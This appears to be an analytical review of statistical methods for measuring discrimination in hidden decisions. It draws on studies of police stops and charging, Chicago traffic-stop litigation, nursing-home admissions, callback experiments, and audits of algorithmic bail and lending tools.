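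They then studied felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the 14,686 Black suspects and 50 percent of the 11,232 white suspects. After adjusting for criminal history, the alleged offence and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black suspects, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. In a similar analysis of gender, the charging rate was 2.5 points higher for men than for comparable women (interval 1.4 to 3.7).

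The researchers conclude that race had a limited effect on charging in this county. An unrecorded factor as influential as criminal history couldn't change the sign of the race estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offence could. The data lacked some information prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence, so the result is moderately strong evidence of a limited effect but doesn't rule out bias.

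Gaebler and colleagues also question whether any starting point is free of selection. Knox and colleagues start their analysis when an officer sees a civilian, but the officer may be patrolling that street because of who lives there. A researcher could always start earlier and find another decision that race might have influenced. On this view, studying decisions after an arrest is as legitimate as studying decisions after a sighting, as long as researchers say which decisions they are studying.

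Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that subset ignorability is very unlikely to hold for police use of force. If officers stop Black civilians for assault and jaywalking but white civilians only for assault, the assumption requires officers to be equally violent towards jaywalkers and people committing assault. If there are also anti-white stops, or if officers meet the two groups in different circumstances, the assumption could hold because several biases cancel out, but only by coincidence. Even an experiment that randomly assigned civilians to encounters couldn't guarantee that the assumption holds, because officers' decisions about whom to stop would make the groups different again.

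The reply identifies two situations in which subset ignorability holds without a coincidence. Either officers don't discriminate in whom they stop, or no unrecorded factor influences both the stop and the later decision. An officer's suspicion or mood influences both the stop and the use of force, because the same officer decides both, and officers seldom record it. A prosecutor who works only from a case file doesn't share the officer's mood, and a researcher with the whole file can account for any suspicion the officer recorded there. So the objection is strong against studies of police force and much weaker against studies of charging with good records.

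The two sides disagree less on this than their tone suggests. The draft that Knox and colleagues answered treated the difference between one decider and two as unimportant, but a later version calls measuring discrimination by a single decider "challenging" and gives officers' use of force as the main example.

They still disagree about which question to ask. If the file in the invented example recorded whether each encounter was serious, an analyst could compare serious stops and correctly find that officers used force on 44 percent of Black civilians and 40 percent of white civilians. This answers the question that Gaebler and colleagues ask, but only for serious stops, because the minor stops include no white civilians. Knox and colleagues would count 20 uses of force due to race, including 16 in minor stops where officers would have let a white person pass. Their broader question is the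 one to answer when measuring how much force Black residents suffer because of their race, though someone deciding whether to retrain prosecutors needs an answer to the narrower one.

A fair second decision can also pass on the effects of an unfair first one. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of 1,637 drug-possession cases from their data, in which prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly identical rates. Yet 62 percent of the 748 people charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Similarly, an employer could use this approach to check whether its interviewers treat the applicants they meet equally, but not whether the screening tool that chose those applicants was fair.

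### Combining decision rates and hit rates

Outcome tests have a well-known flaw, called inframarginality: hit rates can differ between groups even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose officers search any driver who seems at least 10 percent likely to have contraband. Among the white drivers above that line, half have a 10 percent chance and half a 50 percent chance, so 30 percent of searches find contraband. Among the Black drivers above it, four-fifths have a 10 percent chance and one-fifth a 50 percent chance, so 18 percent do. The same problem affects the 34 percent floor on racial stops, which is valid only if the recorded circumstances make encounters with the two groups alike.

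*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) addresses this flaw by also comparing decision rates. Its test indicates discrimination against Black drivers only if officers search them more often than white drivers *and* find contraband less often.

Suppose officers apply the same standard to both groups. If Black drivers are generally less likely to carry contraband, officers will search them less often. If they are generally more likely to carry it, searches of Black drivers will succeed more often. In neither case will officers search Black drivers more often but with a lower success rate, so officers who show that pattern must be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

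The proof assumes that one group's share of drivers rises or falls steadily as the estimated risk increases. This assumption can fail if officers judge one group's risk much more accurately than the other's. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, law-school applicants, defendants awaiting trial and police stops, and that moderate violations rarely caused the test to give a wrong result in simulations.

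They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. By hit rates alone, about a third of the agencies would have appeared to search white people on weaker evidence than Black people, a result that conflicts with most other research.

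The test requires records of people whom officers stopped but did not search, which stop files contain. The same files can't be used to test the stop decision, because they don't record how many people officers let pass. The test also doesn't measure how much discrimination there is. But it doesn't assume that the recorded circumstances capture everything relevant, so it is one of the better options when an auditor has decision rates and reliable outcomes but few details about each person.

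### Estimating who was on the street

A second source of data can supply some of what a stop file leaves out. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, study how many times likelier police are to use force on a Black civilian than on a white one in similar encounters, counting bias in both the stop and the force. This ratio is

$$\frac{t_B}{t_W} \times \frac{\text{stops of Black civilians}}{\text{stops of white civilians}} \times \frac{\text{encounters with white civilians}}{\text{encounters with Black civilians}}$$

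In the invented example, it is $0.75 \times 2 \times 1$, or 1.5, which matches the ratio of 60 to 40 uses of force. The stop file contains every term except the last fraction.

Earlier researchers estimated that fraction from the number of Black and white residents in each police precinct. But officers also encounter commuters and visitors. Huang and colleagues used anonymous phone-location data to estimate how much time residents of each New York precinct spend in every other precinct, and adjusted each precinct's racial mix accordingly. The adjustment changed the estimates considerably, but Huang and colleagues still found substantial bias against Black people. Phone data show who is in the area, which is closer than a census to the population officers encounter, but they don't show whom an officer noticed.

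### Stops missing from Chicago's file

In Chicago, dispatch logs showed that the police file of traffic stops was incomplete. Illinois law requires the city's police to report their traffic stops to the state transport department, and city dispatchers separately log stops to track where officers are. Five drivers are suing the city over what they describe as a programme of mass traffic stops aimed at Black and Latino people. Their lawyers hired Dean Knox, who co-wrote the New York study, as an expert.

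Knox (2025), in *Declaration of Dean Knox, Ph.D*, compared the two records:

| Year | Stops police reported | Stops in the dispatch log | Unreported, at least | Share of logged stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 85,835 | 390,192 | 304,357 | 78.0% |
| 2019 | 598,165 | 894,495 | 296,330 | 33.1% |
| 2022 | 511,482 | 664,089 | 152,607 | 23.0% |
| 2024 | 292,987 | 505,995 | 213,008 | 42.1% |

These are minimum figures because some stops may appear in neither record. Knox checked whether dispatchers had logged the same stop more than once and found that only 7.3 percent of entries were within a tenth of a mile and ten minutes of another. Stronger evidence comes from the police department, which acknowledged failing to report about 211,000 stops in 2024, according to a news report that Knox cites. That number is within 1 percent of Knox's figure.

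Because the number of missing stops is known, we can calculate how much they could change each group's share. From 2015 to 2024, police reported about 3.7 million stops, of which 57.9 percent involved Black drivers and 13.6 percent white drivers. The dispatch log contains about 2.1 million more. If every reported stop is also in the log, and the drivers in the unreported stops could be of any race, Black drivers accounted for between 37 and 73 percent of all logged stops, and white drivers for between 9 and 45 percent. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish that police stopped more Black drivers than white drivers. But for the numbers to be equal, at least 79 percent of the unreported stops would have to involve white drivers, which is very hard to believe.

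The dispatch log can be used to measure unreported stops, but like the stop file, it contains nothing about drivers whom officers let pass, so it can't show what share of stops were racial stops. Knox used other evidence for that part of the case, including GPS-based estimates of who drives in Chicago. Knox also reports that police searched Black and Latino drivers more often after a stop and found contraband less often, the pattern that Gaebler and Goel's test is designed to detect.

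The city challenged Knox's statistical methods. In the ACLU of Illinois' *Plaintiffs Reply in Support of Refiled Motion* (2026), the drivers' lawyers called those challenges "inapt and incorrect". In June 2024, Judge Mary Rowland had already allowed the discrimination claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Must Face Discrimination Claims by Black, Latino Drivers* (2024).

On July 27, 2026, Rowland granted class certification, which lets the five drivers also sue on behalf of others (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). The court found "a substantial amount of evidence" that police disproportionately stop Black and Latino drivers, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Statement on court ruling granting class certification in Chicago traffic stop case*. ABA Journal's *Black, Latino drivers win certification in traffic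 stop bias suit* reports that, according to the order, the city does not dispute the drivers' evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the city's earlier challenge to Knox's methods. The ruling does not decide whether the police discriminated.

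## Placement records and field experiments compared

American nursing homes decide whom to admit, but no public file lists the people they refuse. Government records show which home each resident entered, but not whether a patient in a bad home preferred it or had no other offer. The offer of a bed is the hidden decision, and the placement is the downstream choice. The offer is a gatekeeping decision because nobody can move in without one. Placement records closely match the interview log, except that they don't show which homes a family approached.

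Gandhi (2018), in *Picking Your Patients*, analysed 555,166 stays at 971 California nursing homes between 2004 and 2006. These homes had financial reasons to be selective, since private patients brought in 38 percent more per day than patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, paid more than three times the Medicaid rate, but only for a limited time after a hospital stay. Federal and state laws restrict discrimination against Medicaid patients, but people in the field disagree about whether it continues. In a 1999 federal investigation, 70 percent of the hospital discharge planners surveyed said that homes denied access for financial reasons somewhat or very often, while fewer than 4 percent of Medicaid officials agreed.

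Worst-case bounds are too wide to resolve this. The average patient had about 47 homes within 20 kilometres and entered one of them. If every patient counts as a possible applicant to every nearby home, the homes could have offered a bed in anywhere from 2 to 100 percent of cases.

### The occupancy test

Gandhi's test relies on an empty bed being worth more when few are left. A home with twenty empty beds loses little by taking a Medicaid patient, because it will still have room if a Medicare patient arrives tomorrow, but a home with one empty bed might have to turn that Medicare patient away. A home that picks its patients should therefore become pickier as it fills up. If a home takes whoever comes first, the mix of people it admits should be the same when it is nearly full as when it has many empty beds, whatever those people's preferences are.

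Gandhi ranked each home's days from emptiest to fullest and estimated how the characteristics of new residents changed along that ranking, comparing each home only with itself.

| New residents | Average | Change from a home's emptiest to its fullest days |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for Medicaid | 31.2% | −4.4 points |
| Predicted length of stay | 91 days | −31 days |
| Have dementia | 24.6% | −0.9 points |
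| Black | 7.4% | −0.3 points |
| Hispanic | 10.9% | −0.6 points |

The changes in Medicaid eligibility and length of stay are far too large to be due to chance, but the change for Black residents is only about twice its standard error.

One of the test's two assumptions is that the mix of people seeking a place doesn't change as a home fills up. Gandhi checked this by looking at everyone who needed a nursing home in the area, including those who went elsewhere. Among them, the share eligible for Medicaid fell by 0.4 percentage points between a home's emptiest and fullest days, about a twelfth of the fall among the people the home admitted.

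The other assumption is that patients don't choose a home because of temporary changes in its occupancy. Nobody can test this with placement records, but it is plausible because families can rarely observe such changes. Gandhi notes that critics even accuse homes of falsely telling unwanted patients that every bed is taken.

Under these assumptions, the unknown take-up rate cancels out. A group's admission rate at a home is its offer rate times its take-up rate. If take-up is the same on full and empty days, any change in the admission rate must come from the offers. Write $d_M$ and $y_M$ for Medicaid patients' offer and admission rates, and $d_O$ and $y_O$ for everyone else's. Then

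$$\frac{(d_M/d_O)_{\text{full}}}{(d_M/d_O)_{\text{empty}}} = \frac{(y_M/y_O)_{\text{full}}}{(y_M/y_O)_{\text{empty}}}$$

The right-hand side follows from the table. A fall of 4.4 points around an average of 31.2 percent means that homes admitted about 50 Medicaid patients for every 100 others on their emptiest days and 41 on their fullest, a ratio of roughly 0.8. So if homes with plenty of room don't favour Medicaid patients, a Medicaid patient's chance of an offer on the fullest days is at most about four-fifths of another patient's. This is approximate because it treats all the homes as one average home, but it establishes a gap without assuming any floor or cap on take-up. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.96 for Black patients and 0.94 for Hispanic patients.

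A change in the mix of patients a home admits as it fills up is evidence of selection, but the test can miss even severe discrimination. A popular home that refuses every Medicaid patient every day admits the same mix whether it is full or empty, so the test would find nothing. Gandhi therefore calls the test very conservative.

### Estimating preferences and refusals together

To estimate how often homes refuse people, and not just how refusals change with occupancy, Gandhi built a model of both sides of the choice. Cheng (2024), in *Why Are Minorities Disproportionately Concentrated in Low-Quality Nursing Homes?*, and Cheng (2025), in *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers*, used related models. Cheng's version has two equations for each patient $i$ and nearby home $j$:

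$$v_{ij} = \kappa' w_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_{ij} = \psi' x_{ij} + \omega_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is how much the patient likes the home, which depends on features $w_{ij}$ such as distance and quality. The home's willingness to take the patient is $\pi_{ij}$, which depends on features $x_{ij}$ such as the patient's race and condition and how full the home is. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and $\omega_{ij}$ stand for everything unrecorded. The home makes an offer if $\pi_{ij}$ is at least zero, and the patient enters the home they like best among those that made offers. Fitting the model means finding the weights $\kappa$ and $\psi$ that best explain where patients ended up.

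Two sources of variation help separate patients' preferences from homes' refusals. The distance between a home and where a patient used to live affects whether the patient wants that home, but gives the home little reason to refuse the patient. Temporary changes in occupancy affect which patients a home will take, and are assumed not to affect which home a patient wants.

Gandhi estimates that 19 percent of residents did not enter their first choice among the homes with a free bed. Among Medicaid patients with very long expected stays, the figure was 49 percent. Refusals can also look like preferences. When the model ignores refusals, Medicaid patients seem almost indifferent to practical-nurse staffing: a 1 percent increase in staffing raises their demand by only 0.06 percent. When the model allows for refusals, the increase in demand is 0.65 percent.

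Cheng's preliminary 2024 draft estimates the model separately for California, Florida, New York and Texas with data from 2008 to 2010. In all four states, homes appear less willing to admit Black and Hispanic patients than other patients with the same recorded characteristics. The coefficients are hard to interpret directly, so the table converts them into numbers of offers, assuming a home that would make offers to 90 out of 100 patients who are neither Black nor Hispanic.

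| Cheng's model | Offers to 100 similar Black patients | Offers to 100 similar Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2024 paper | 63 | 66 |
| New York, 2024 paper | 69 | 69 |
| Texas, 2024 paper | 61 | 81 |
| California, 2024 paper | 51 | 76 |
| California, 2025 paper | 80 | 88 |

The estimates in the two California rows differ widely, even though the same author used the same kind of model for both. The first paper measures quality mainly by staffing, and the second by how many residents die within 90 days. Only the first paper's model lets patients prefer homes with more residents of their own race. In the 2025 paper, the estimate for Hispanic patients is distinguishable from zero in only some versions of the model.

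Estimates of patients' preferences also differ. In the 2024 paper, Black patients respond less to quality than white patients do, while in the 2025 paper there is no clear difference. Both papers suggest that homes were less willing to admit Black patients, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the model describes patients' preferences.

### Assumptions behind the single numbers

These models narrow a range of 2 to 100 percent to single numbers, so their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Cheng cites a proof by Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini that, under certain technical conditions, two sources of variation like distance and occupancy are enough in principle to identify both sides' preferences. In practice, the estimates also depend on the form of the equations. Occupancy varies within a limited range, and even a home's emptiest day doesn't show what it would do if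 it had no reason to save a bed, so the model has to extrapolate from the observed changes.

The models also need an assumption about how the unrecorded reasons for refusing a patient are related across homes. With 50 homes nearby, there are more than $10^{15}$ possible sets of offers. Gandhi assumes that whatever the records omit about a patient affects every home's judgement equally. If one home makes an offer, so does every home that is currently less selective, which leaves only about 50 possible sets. Cheng assumes instead that unrecorded reasons are independent from one home to the next, and uses a simulation method that doesn't need to list every set. The truth is probably in between, since a patient's aggressive behaviour would put off most homes, while a shortage of beds in women's rooms would affect only one.

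The resulting refusal rates differ. In Cheng's 2025 model, homes refuse 21.7 percent of potential patients. In Gandhi's model, homes refuse fewer than 10 percent of patients who aren't eligible for Medicaid, and between just over 10 and about 30 percent of those who are, depending on how full the home is. The models cover different samples, so their rates needn't match exactly, but any single refusal rate warrants caution.

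Both researchers also assume that every home within a fixed distance is a real option. If a hospital's discharge planner never mentions a home to a Black patient, the model wrongly attributes the missing placement to the patient's preferences or to the home.

### Asking the homes directly

An experiment can avoid most of these assumptions by controlling who asks for a bed. *Measuring selective admissions in nursing homes* (Einav, 2026) describes an experiment that ran between March and August 2025. Researchers used contact forms on the websites of about 3,000 American nursing homes to send messages from fictitious daughters seeking a place for their elderly mothers. Each message described the mother's condition, with a focus on Alzheimer's disease. Some messages mentioned Medicaid, some private payment and some neither. The women's names and email addresses suggested that they were Black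 or white.

Each home was to receive two messages, one from an apparently Black family and one from an apparently white family, with a different payer and condition in each. The main outcome, "availability", is any reply that doesn't indicate a lack of beds. This includes neutral replies, so availability is much weaker than an offer.

The preliminary results appear in J-PAL's *Estimating Selective Admissions in Nursing Homes*, a 2026 funding proposal. Availability was lower for Medicaid patients than for private ones, and lower for patients with memory problems than for others, but it didn't differ by race. The proposal gives no effect sizes or margins of error.

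The results of the experiment and the placement studies are consistent for Medicaid and dementia. In Cheng's 2025 model, homes are 6.3 percentage points more likely to refuse Medicaid patients than other patients, and 3.9 points more likely to refuse patients with Alzheimer's or dementia. This agreement is hard to dismiss because the two methods have very different weaknesses. Their results for race appear to conflict.

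### Whether the results on race conflict

The experiment may have found no racial difference by chance. If the researchers sent all 6,000 planned messages and half received a favourable reply, the margin of error on the difference between Black and white families would be about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The experiment therefore could not rule out a pattern as weak as the one in Gandhi's occupancy test. But Cheng's models imply differences of 10 to 39 points in the example above, which the experiment should have detected easily if homes replied to web messages the way they admit patients in the models.

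The experiment's results might not apply to most nursing home admissions. The families in the experiment were asking on behalf of someone living at home, but in Cheng's national data for 2000 to 2010, 84 percent of new residents came from an acute-care hospital and 11 percent from home. Hospital patients usually reach a nursing home through a discharge planner, and nursing homes could treat those referrals differently from families' inquiries.

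The experiment also stops at the first reply, and a home could answer every message politely but refuse people later. Some homes ask for financial documents before admitting anyone, and use them to predict when a patient's savings will run out and Medicaid will take over. Refusals based on savings would fall more heavily on Black families, who have less wealth on average in the United States. Placement records don't include savings, so in a model fitted to those records, these refusals could appear to be due to race.

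This last explanation seems the most plausible, because it fits both sets of results and the strong evidence that homes care about payment. It would also change the legal question, since refusing people for their lack of savings is closer to disparate impact by race than to disparate treatment. The experiment could test one part of this explanation, that homes use race to guess at wealth. If they do, Black families should get fewer favourable replies only when the message doesn't mention how they will pay.

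The studies also cover different homes at different times. The placement data are at least fifteen years older, and homes may have changed since. The experiment includes only homes that have an online form and accept patients from the community, about a fifth of the country's roughly 15,000 homes. These may be better organised than the rest, or keener to attract patients.

The experiment counts against one reading of the placement studies but doesn't refute them. If homes with web forms had been turning away Black families at first contact in 2025 as often as Cheng's 2024 model suggests, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. Discrimination at a later stage, or through hospital referrals, remains possible.

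Even with equal access to nursing homes, Black and white patients might not receive equal care. *Racial Differences in Nursing Home Value Added* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2025) estimates that nursing homes improve the health of Black patients about 30 percent less than that of white patients. Most of that gap is between similar patients in the same home, so neither placement records nor test inquiries would reveal it.

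### What observed replies still leave unknown

Random assignment identifies the average effect of a name on replies from the homes in the study. It doesn't show how many homes discriminate, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can with individual decisions.

*Audits as Evidence*, by Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters, studies this problem in experiments with fictitious job applications. It defines a job's callback gap $\delta$ as the difference between the probabilities that the employer contacts a white and a Black applicant with otherwise comparable applications. An employer discriminates if $\delta$ is not zero. Nobody can observe $\delta$ for a single job, because a few callbacks give only a rough estimate of a probability.

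Sending several applications from each group helps. If callbacks are independent given an employer's probabilities $p_W$ and $p_B$, the share of jobs that call back both of two white applicants equals the average of $p_W^2$. The other combinations give the averages of $p_B^2$ and $p_W p_B$, and together they give the average of $\delta^2$:

$$E[\delta^2] = E[p_W^2] - 2E[p_W p_B] + E[p_B^2]$$

A small average gap with a large spread means that some employers must be discriminating heavily. More precisely, the share of jobs with a gap is at least

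$$\frac{(E[\delta])^2}{E[\delta^2]}$$

Across three experiments, two on race and one on sex, Kline and Walters found that the standard deviation of the callback gap averaged about twice its mean. If the ratio is exactly two, employers discriminate in at least 20 percent of jobs, and possibly in all of them, because every employer might have a slight preference. Kline and Walters tighten these bounds by using more detailed callback patterns, but no finite number of applications can rule out tiny gaps.

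Some patterns are very informative about individual employers. In one of the race experiments, at least 85 percent of the jobs that contacted both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. The 2019 version uses the term "illegal discrimination". The version published in *Econometrica* in 2021, titled *Reasonable Doubt*, keeps the 85 percent figure but drops the word "illegal".

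To study how a regulator might use such experiments, the 2019 version adds a model with two types of employer, those that discriminate and those that don't. The model estimates that 17 percent discriminate by race. This can be below a fifth because the ratio differs between experiments. With ten applications per job, a regulator could detect 7 to 10 percent of the discriminating employers while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, that means catching 12 to 17 of the 170 that discriminate and wrongly accusing at most one or two. A more cautious rule, which allows for uncertainty about how callback rates are distributed that the data can't fully resolve, would lead to more investigations and more errors.

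The nursing-home experiment supports even weaker conclusions about individual homes. Each home received only one message from each racial group, so the experiment can't identify how much the gap varies between homes. The finding of no average difference therefore puts no useful limit on the share of homes that discriminate.

### From test inquiries to real applicants

Even a perfect measure of how homes respond to test inquiries wouldn't give the disparity among real families, because families don't choose homes at random. Suppose half the homes reply favourably to 80 percent of inquiries and the other half to 40 percent, regardless of race. An experiment that contacts every home equally often would correctly find no racial difference. But if white families send three-quarters of their inquiries to the more welcoming homes and Black families send only a quarter of theirs to those homes, 70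 percent of white families' inquiries and 50 percent of Black families' will succeed. This 20-point gap arises even though no home treats anyone differently because of race. Test queries sent to an AI model may likewise not represent real use.

Some families may not ask homes that they expect to refuse them. As UCLA Anderson Review's *How Nursing Homes Selectively Admit Patients for Optimal Profits* points out, it is hard to know where patients would have sought a place if they had expected to be accepted. In a field experiment, researchers can write as a fictitious daughter to every home on their list, including those a real daughter might skip because she has heard they are hopeless.

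Test inquiries can still narrow the bounds if applicants need a favourable reply to get any further. In the earlier example, the employer's log shows that 30 percent of group A and 18 percent of group B attended an interview. Suppose that applicants reach the screening tool only if they first send an inquiry and receive a favourable reply. If half of the test inquiries from each group succeed, and real inquiries fare equally well, the tool can't have invited more than half of either group. Its decision rate is then between 30 and 50 percent for group A and between 18 and 50 percent for group B, so the decision gap is between −20 and 32 percentage points. Without the test inquiries, the range was −70 to 82.

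The range still includes zero, because equal replies to inquiries leave the tool's own decisions unknown. The calculation is even weaker for nursing homes. Most patients arrive through a hospital and never fill in a web form, so the reply rate puts no upper limit on how many of them receive an offer.

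## Audits of deployed algorithmic systems

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no audit that bounded a hidden AI decision using only downstream choices. Companies or regulators may have done this without publishing, but the public evidence on the method comes from human decisions such as police stops. Algorithm researchers have mostly applied bounds to other kinds of missing data. For example, Rho and colleagues computed ranges for the sources of racial differences in COMPAS scores, but the scores themselves were recorded. Two other projects show how bounds work on algorithmic decisions when outcomes or group labels are missing.

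### Bail recommendations in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The tool does not use race or gender.

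*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies 1,891 first arrests. The data include the tool's recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
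| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool a little more often after seeing its recommendation, but demanded cash bail about as often as before.

If the county had kept only the judge's decisions, an auditor who treated them as the tool's recommendations would think the tool recommended cash bail in about 26 percent of cases, when the true figure was 35 percent. Comparisons between groups could be much less accurate. If the judge and the tool agree in 75.5 percent of cases in each group, then under the agreement formula the gap in recommendations could differ from the gap in bail decisions by up to 49 points in either direction. Unless the racial gap in bail decisions were larger than that, the auditor couldn't tell which group the tool had recommended bail for more often.

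A small gap in final decisions doesn't rule out a large disparity in how a tool treats two groups. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, defines "algorithmic sensitivity" as the average change in a person's chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees a better prediction instead of a worse one. If the sensitivity is 5 percentage points in both groups, a tool that gave everyone in group A the better prediction and everyone in group B the worse one would add only 5 percentage points to the gap in admissions.

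Ben-Michael and colleagues had the tool's recommendations, so they could ask whether the tool would have made better decisions than the judge. But they did not know how the people who had to post cash bail would have behaved if the judge had released them on a signature. They counted two kinds of error, releasing someone who then misbehaves and demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved.

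When the judge and the tool agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference between their error rates. When the tool recommended cash bail but the judge released the person anyway, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. The uncertainty comes from people whom the tool would have released but the judge did not. Each of these cases is an error by the tool if the person would have misbehaved, and otherwise an error by the judge.

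The range for the difference in error rates is therefore twice as wide as the share of such people. They made up 9.4 percent of cases when the judge decided alone and 7.4 percent when the judge saw the recommendation, so the ranges are about 19 and 15 percentage points wide. The ranges widen as a judge overrules recommendations to release more often. The researchers narrowed them further by combining the two halves of the experiment, since random assignment makes the cases in both halves alike.

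The difference in unnecessary bail between the judge with and without the tool can be estimated as a single number rather than a range. Nobody can count how often the judge demanded bail unnecessarily, but the share of people who would have behaved if released is the same in both halves. If the judge released fewer of these people after seeing recommendations, unnecessary bail must have risen by the same amount.

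Showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to the error rate. Following the tool automatically would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, particularly for non-white arrestees, and the bounds on the overall increase excluded zero. Given the same facts about each arrestee, Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge. These interim results cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial and concern accuracy, not disparate treatment. Because the tool does not use race as an input, the greater harm to non-white arrestees looks more like disparate impact.

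*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses bounds to examine whether a company could replace its algorithm with a better one when some outcomes are missing. In some cases, the method can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and has decision rates at least as equal between them, whatever the missing outcomes were. This would be useful in a disparate-impact case, where the existence of a less discriminatory alternative can be decisive. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

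### Lenders that do not record race

American lenders may not collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used this approach in a car-loan case against Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, treat the audit as a problem of two files that nobody can join: a lender's file with decisions, surnames and postcodes, and a census file with surnames, postcodes and race. They prove that the two files generally cannot determine the disparity, however large they are, and derive the sharp bounds on it.

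Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two postcodes. In the first postcode, 90 percent of applicants belong to group A, and in the second, 90 percent belong to group B. The lender approves 750 applications from the first and 450 from the second. Group B's 100 applicants in the first postcode could have received between none and 100 of the approvals there. In the second, group A's 100 applicants received at most 100 approvals, so between 350 and 450 went to group B. In total, group B received between 350 and 550 approvals and group A between 650 and 850. Each group has 1,000 applicants, so group B's approval rate is between 10 and 50 percentage points lower than group A's.

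These bounds establish a gap because the postcodes are good proxies for group. If each postcode's majority were 70 percent instead of 90, the range would be −30 to 80 points. A common shortcut divides each postcode's approvals between the groups in proportion to their numbers, which gives a single figure of 24 points when the majorities are 90 percent. That figure is right if approval doesn't depend on group within a postcode, but whether it does is part of what an audit for discrimination is meant to find out.

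Kallus and colleagues applied their bounds to mortgage lending and to doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. They report that better proxies and additional assumptions can narrow the bounds. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no variables each. The bounds contained the true disparity every time. They also estimated the disparity by averaging all the possible values. This estimate was nearly right on average across the simulations, but its typical error was about 15 points, so it could easily have the wrong sign in any one audit.

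The missing variable is different in each of these problems:

| | Decision | Later choice or outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview log | Missing | On file | On file |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | On file | Missing for people given cash bail | On file |
| Kallus and colleagues | On file | Sometimes on file | Missing |

An auditor of a deployed system may have no record of either the decisions or the applicants' groups. Suppose the interview log lists only applicants' postcodes, which have the same 90 percent majorities as before. Of 1,000 applicants from each postcode, 288 from the first and 192 from the second attended an interview. These totals are consistent with the running example's attendance rates of 30 percent for group A and 18 percent for group B, but group A's rate could be anywhere from 18.8 to 38.8 percent and group B's from 9.2 to 29.2 percent. If at least 70 percent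 of invited people attend, the decision gap is between −23 and 46 points, compared with 4 to 25 points when groups are on file. Even if everyone invited attends, the range is −10 to 30 points, so no assumption about take-up alone can establish a gap.

### Rankings and job advertisements

A 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, which Kallus and colleagues cite, found a gender disparity in who received advertisements for careers in science and technology. Such a disparity would be hard to establish from clicks, because a platform does more than decide whether to show an advertisement.

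Suppose a job site shows a vacancy to 10,000 people in each of two groups, on the first screen for group A and on the third for group B. If 3 percent click on a vacancy on the first screen and 1 percent on the third, the site records 300 clicks from group A and 100 from group B. An auditor who checks only whether the site showed the vacancy would find equal decision rates and might conclude that group B was less interested. An assumed cap on the difference in take-up would also fail, even if the two groups have identical interests, because the site's choice of position makes their click rates differ.

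The auditor could instead count only the first screen as a favourable decision. But people can also click on the third screen, so a favourable decision would no longer be necessary for a click.

Competition for places causes a different problem, because the decision about one person depends on who else applied. If a recruiter sees only the ten highest-ranked applicants, changing one person's group can move somebody else into or out of the top ten. $D_i(A)$ and $D_i(B)$ therefore have a clear meaning only if the auditor holds the other applicants fixed. In advertising, advertisers also compete with each other. If cosmetics companies pay more to reach women, a job advertisement with a limited budget may go mostly to men even though neither the employer nor the platform's software uses gender. Whether that is disparate treatment depends on whom the auditor regards as the decision-maker.

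A fixed number of places can also narrow the auditor's bounds. Suppose the screening tool in the running example sends exactly 550 invitations to its 2,000 applicants. At least 300 went to group A and at least 180 to group B, so group A received at most 370 and group B at most 250. The decision gap is therefore between 5 and 19 points, without any assumption about take-up. With 600 invitations, the range would be 0 to 24 points, and with more than 600 it would include gaps favoring either group. An advertiser's bill may provide a similar total, but it usually counts how often the platform displayed the advertisement, and one person may see it several times.

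### Several vendors between the applicant and the record

Employers often buy software from more than one company. A job board might decide who sees a vacancy, a second vendor's tool might score the applications, and a third company's assistant might offer interview times. If the employer records only interviews, the bounds apply to the whole chain and don't show which vendor caused a gap.

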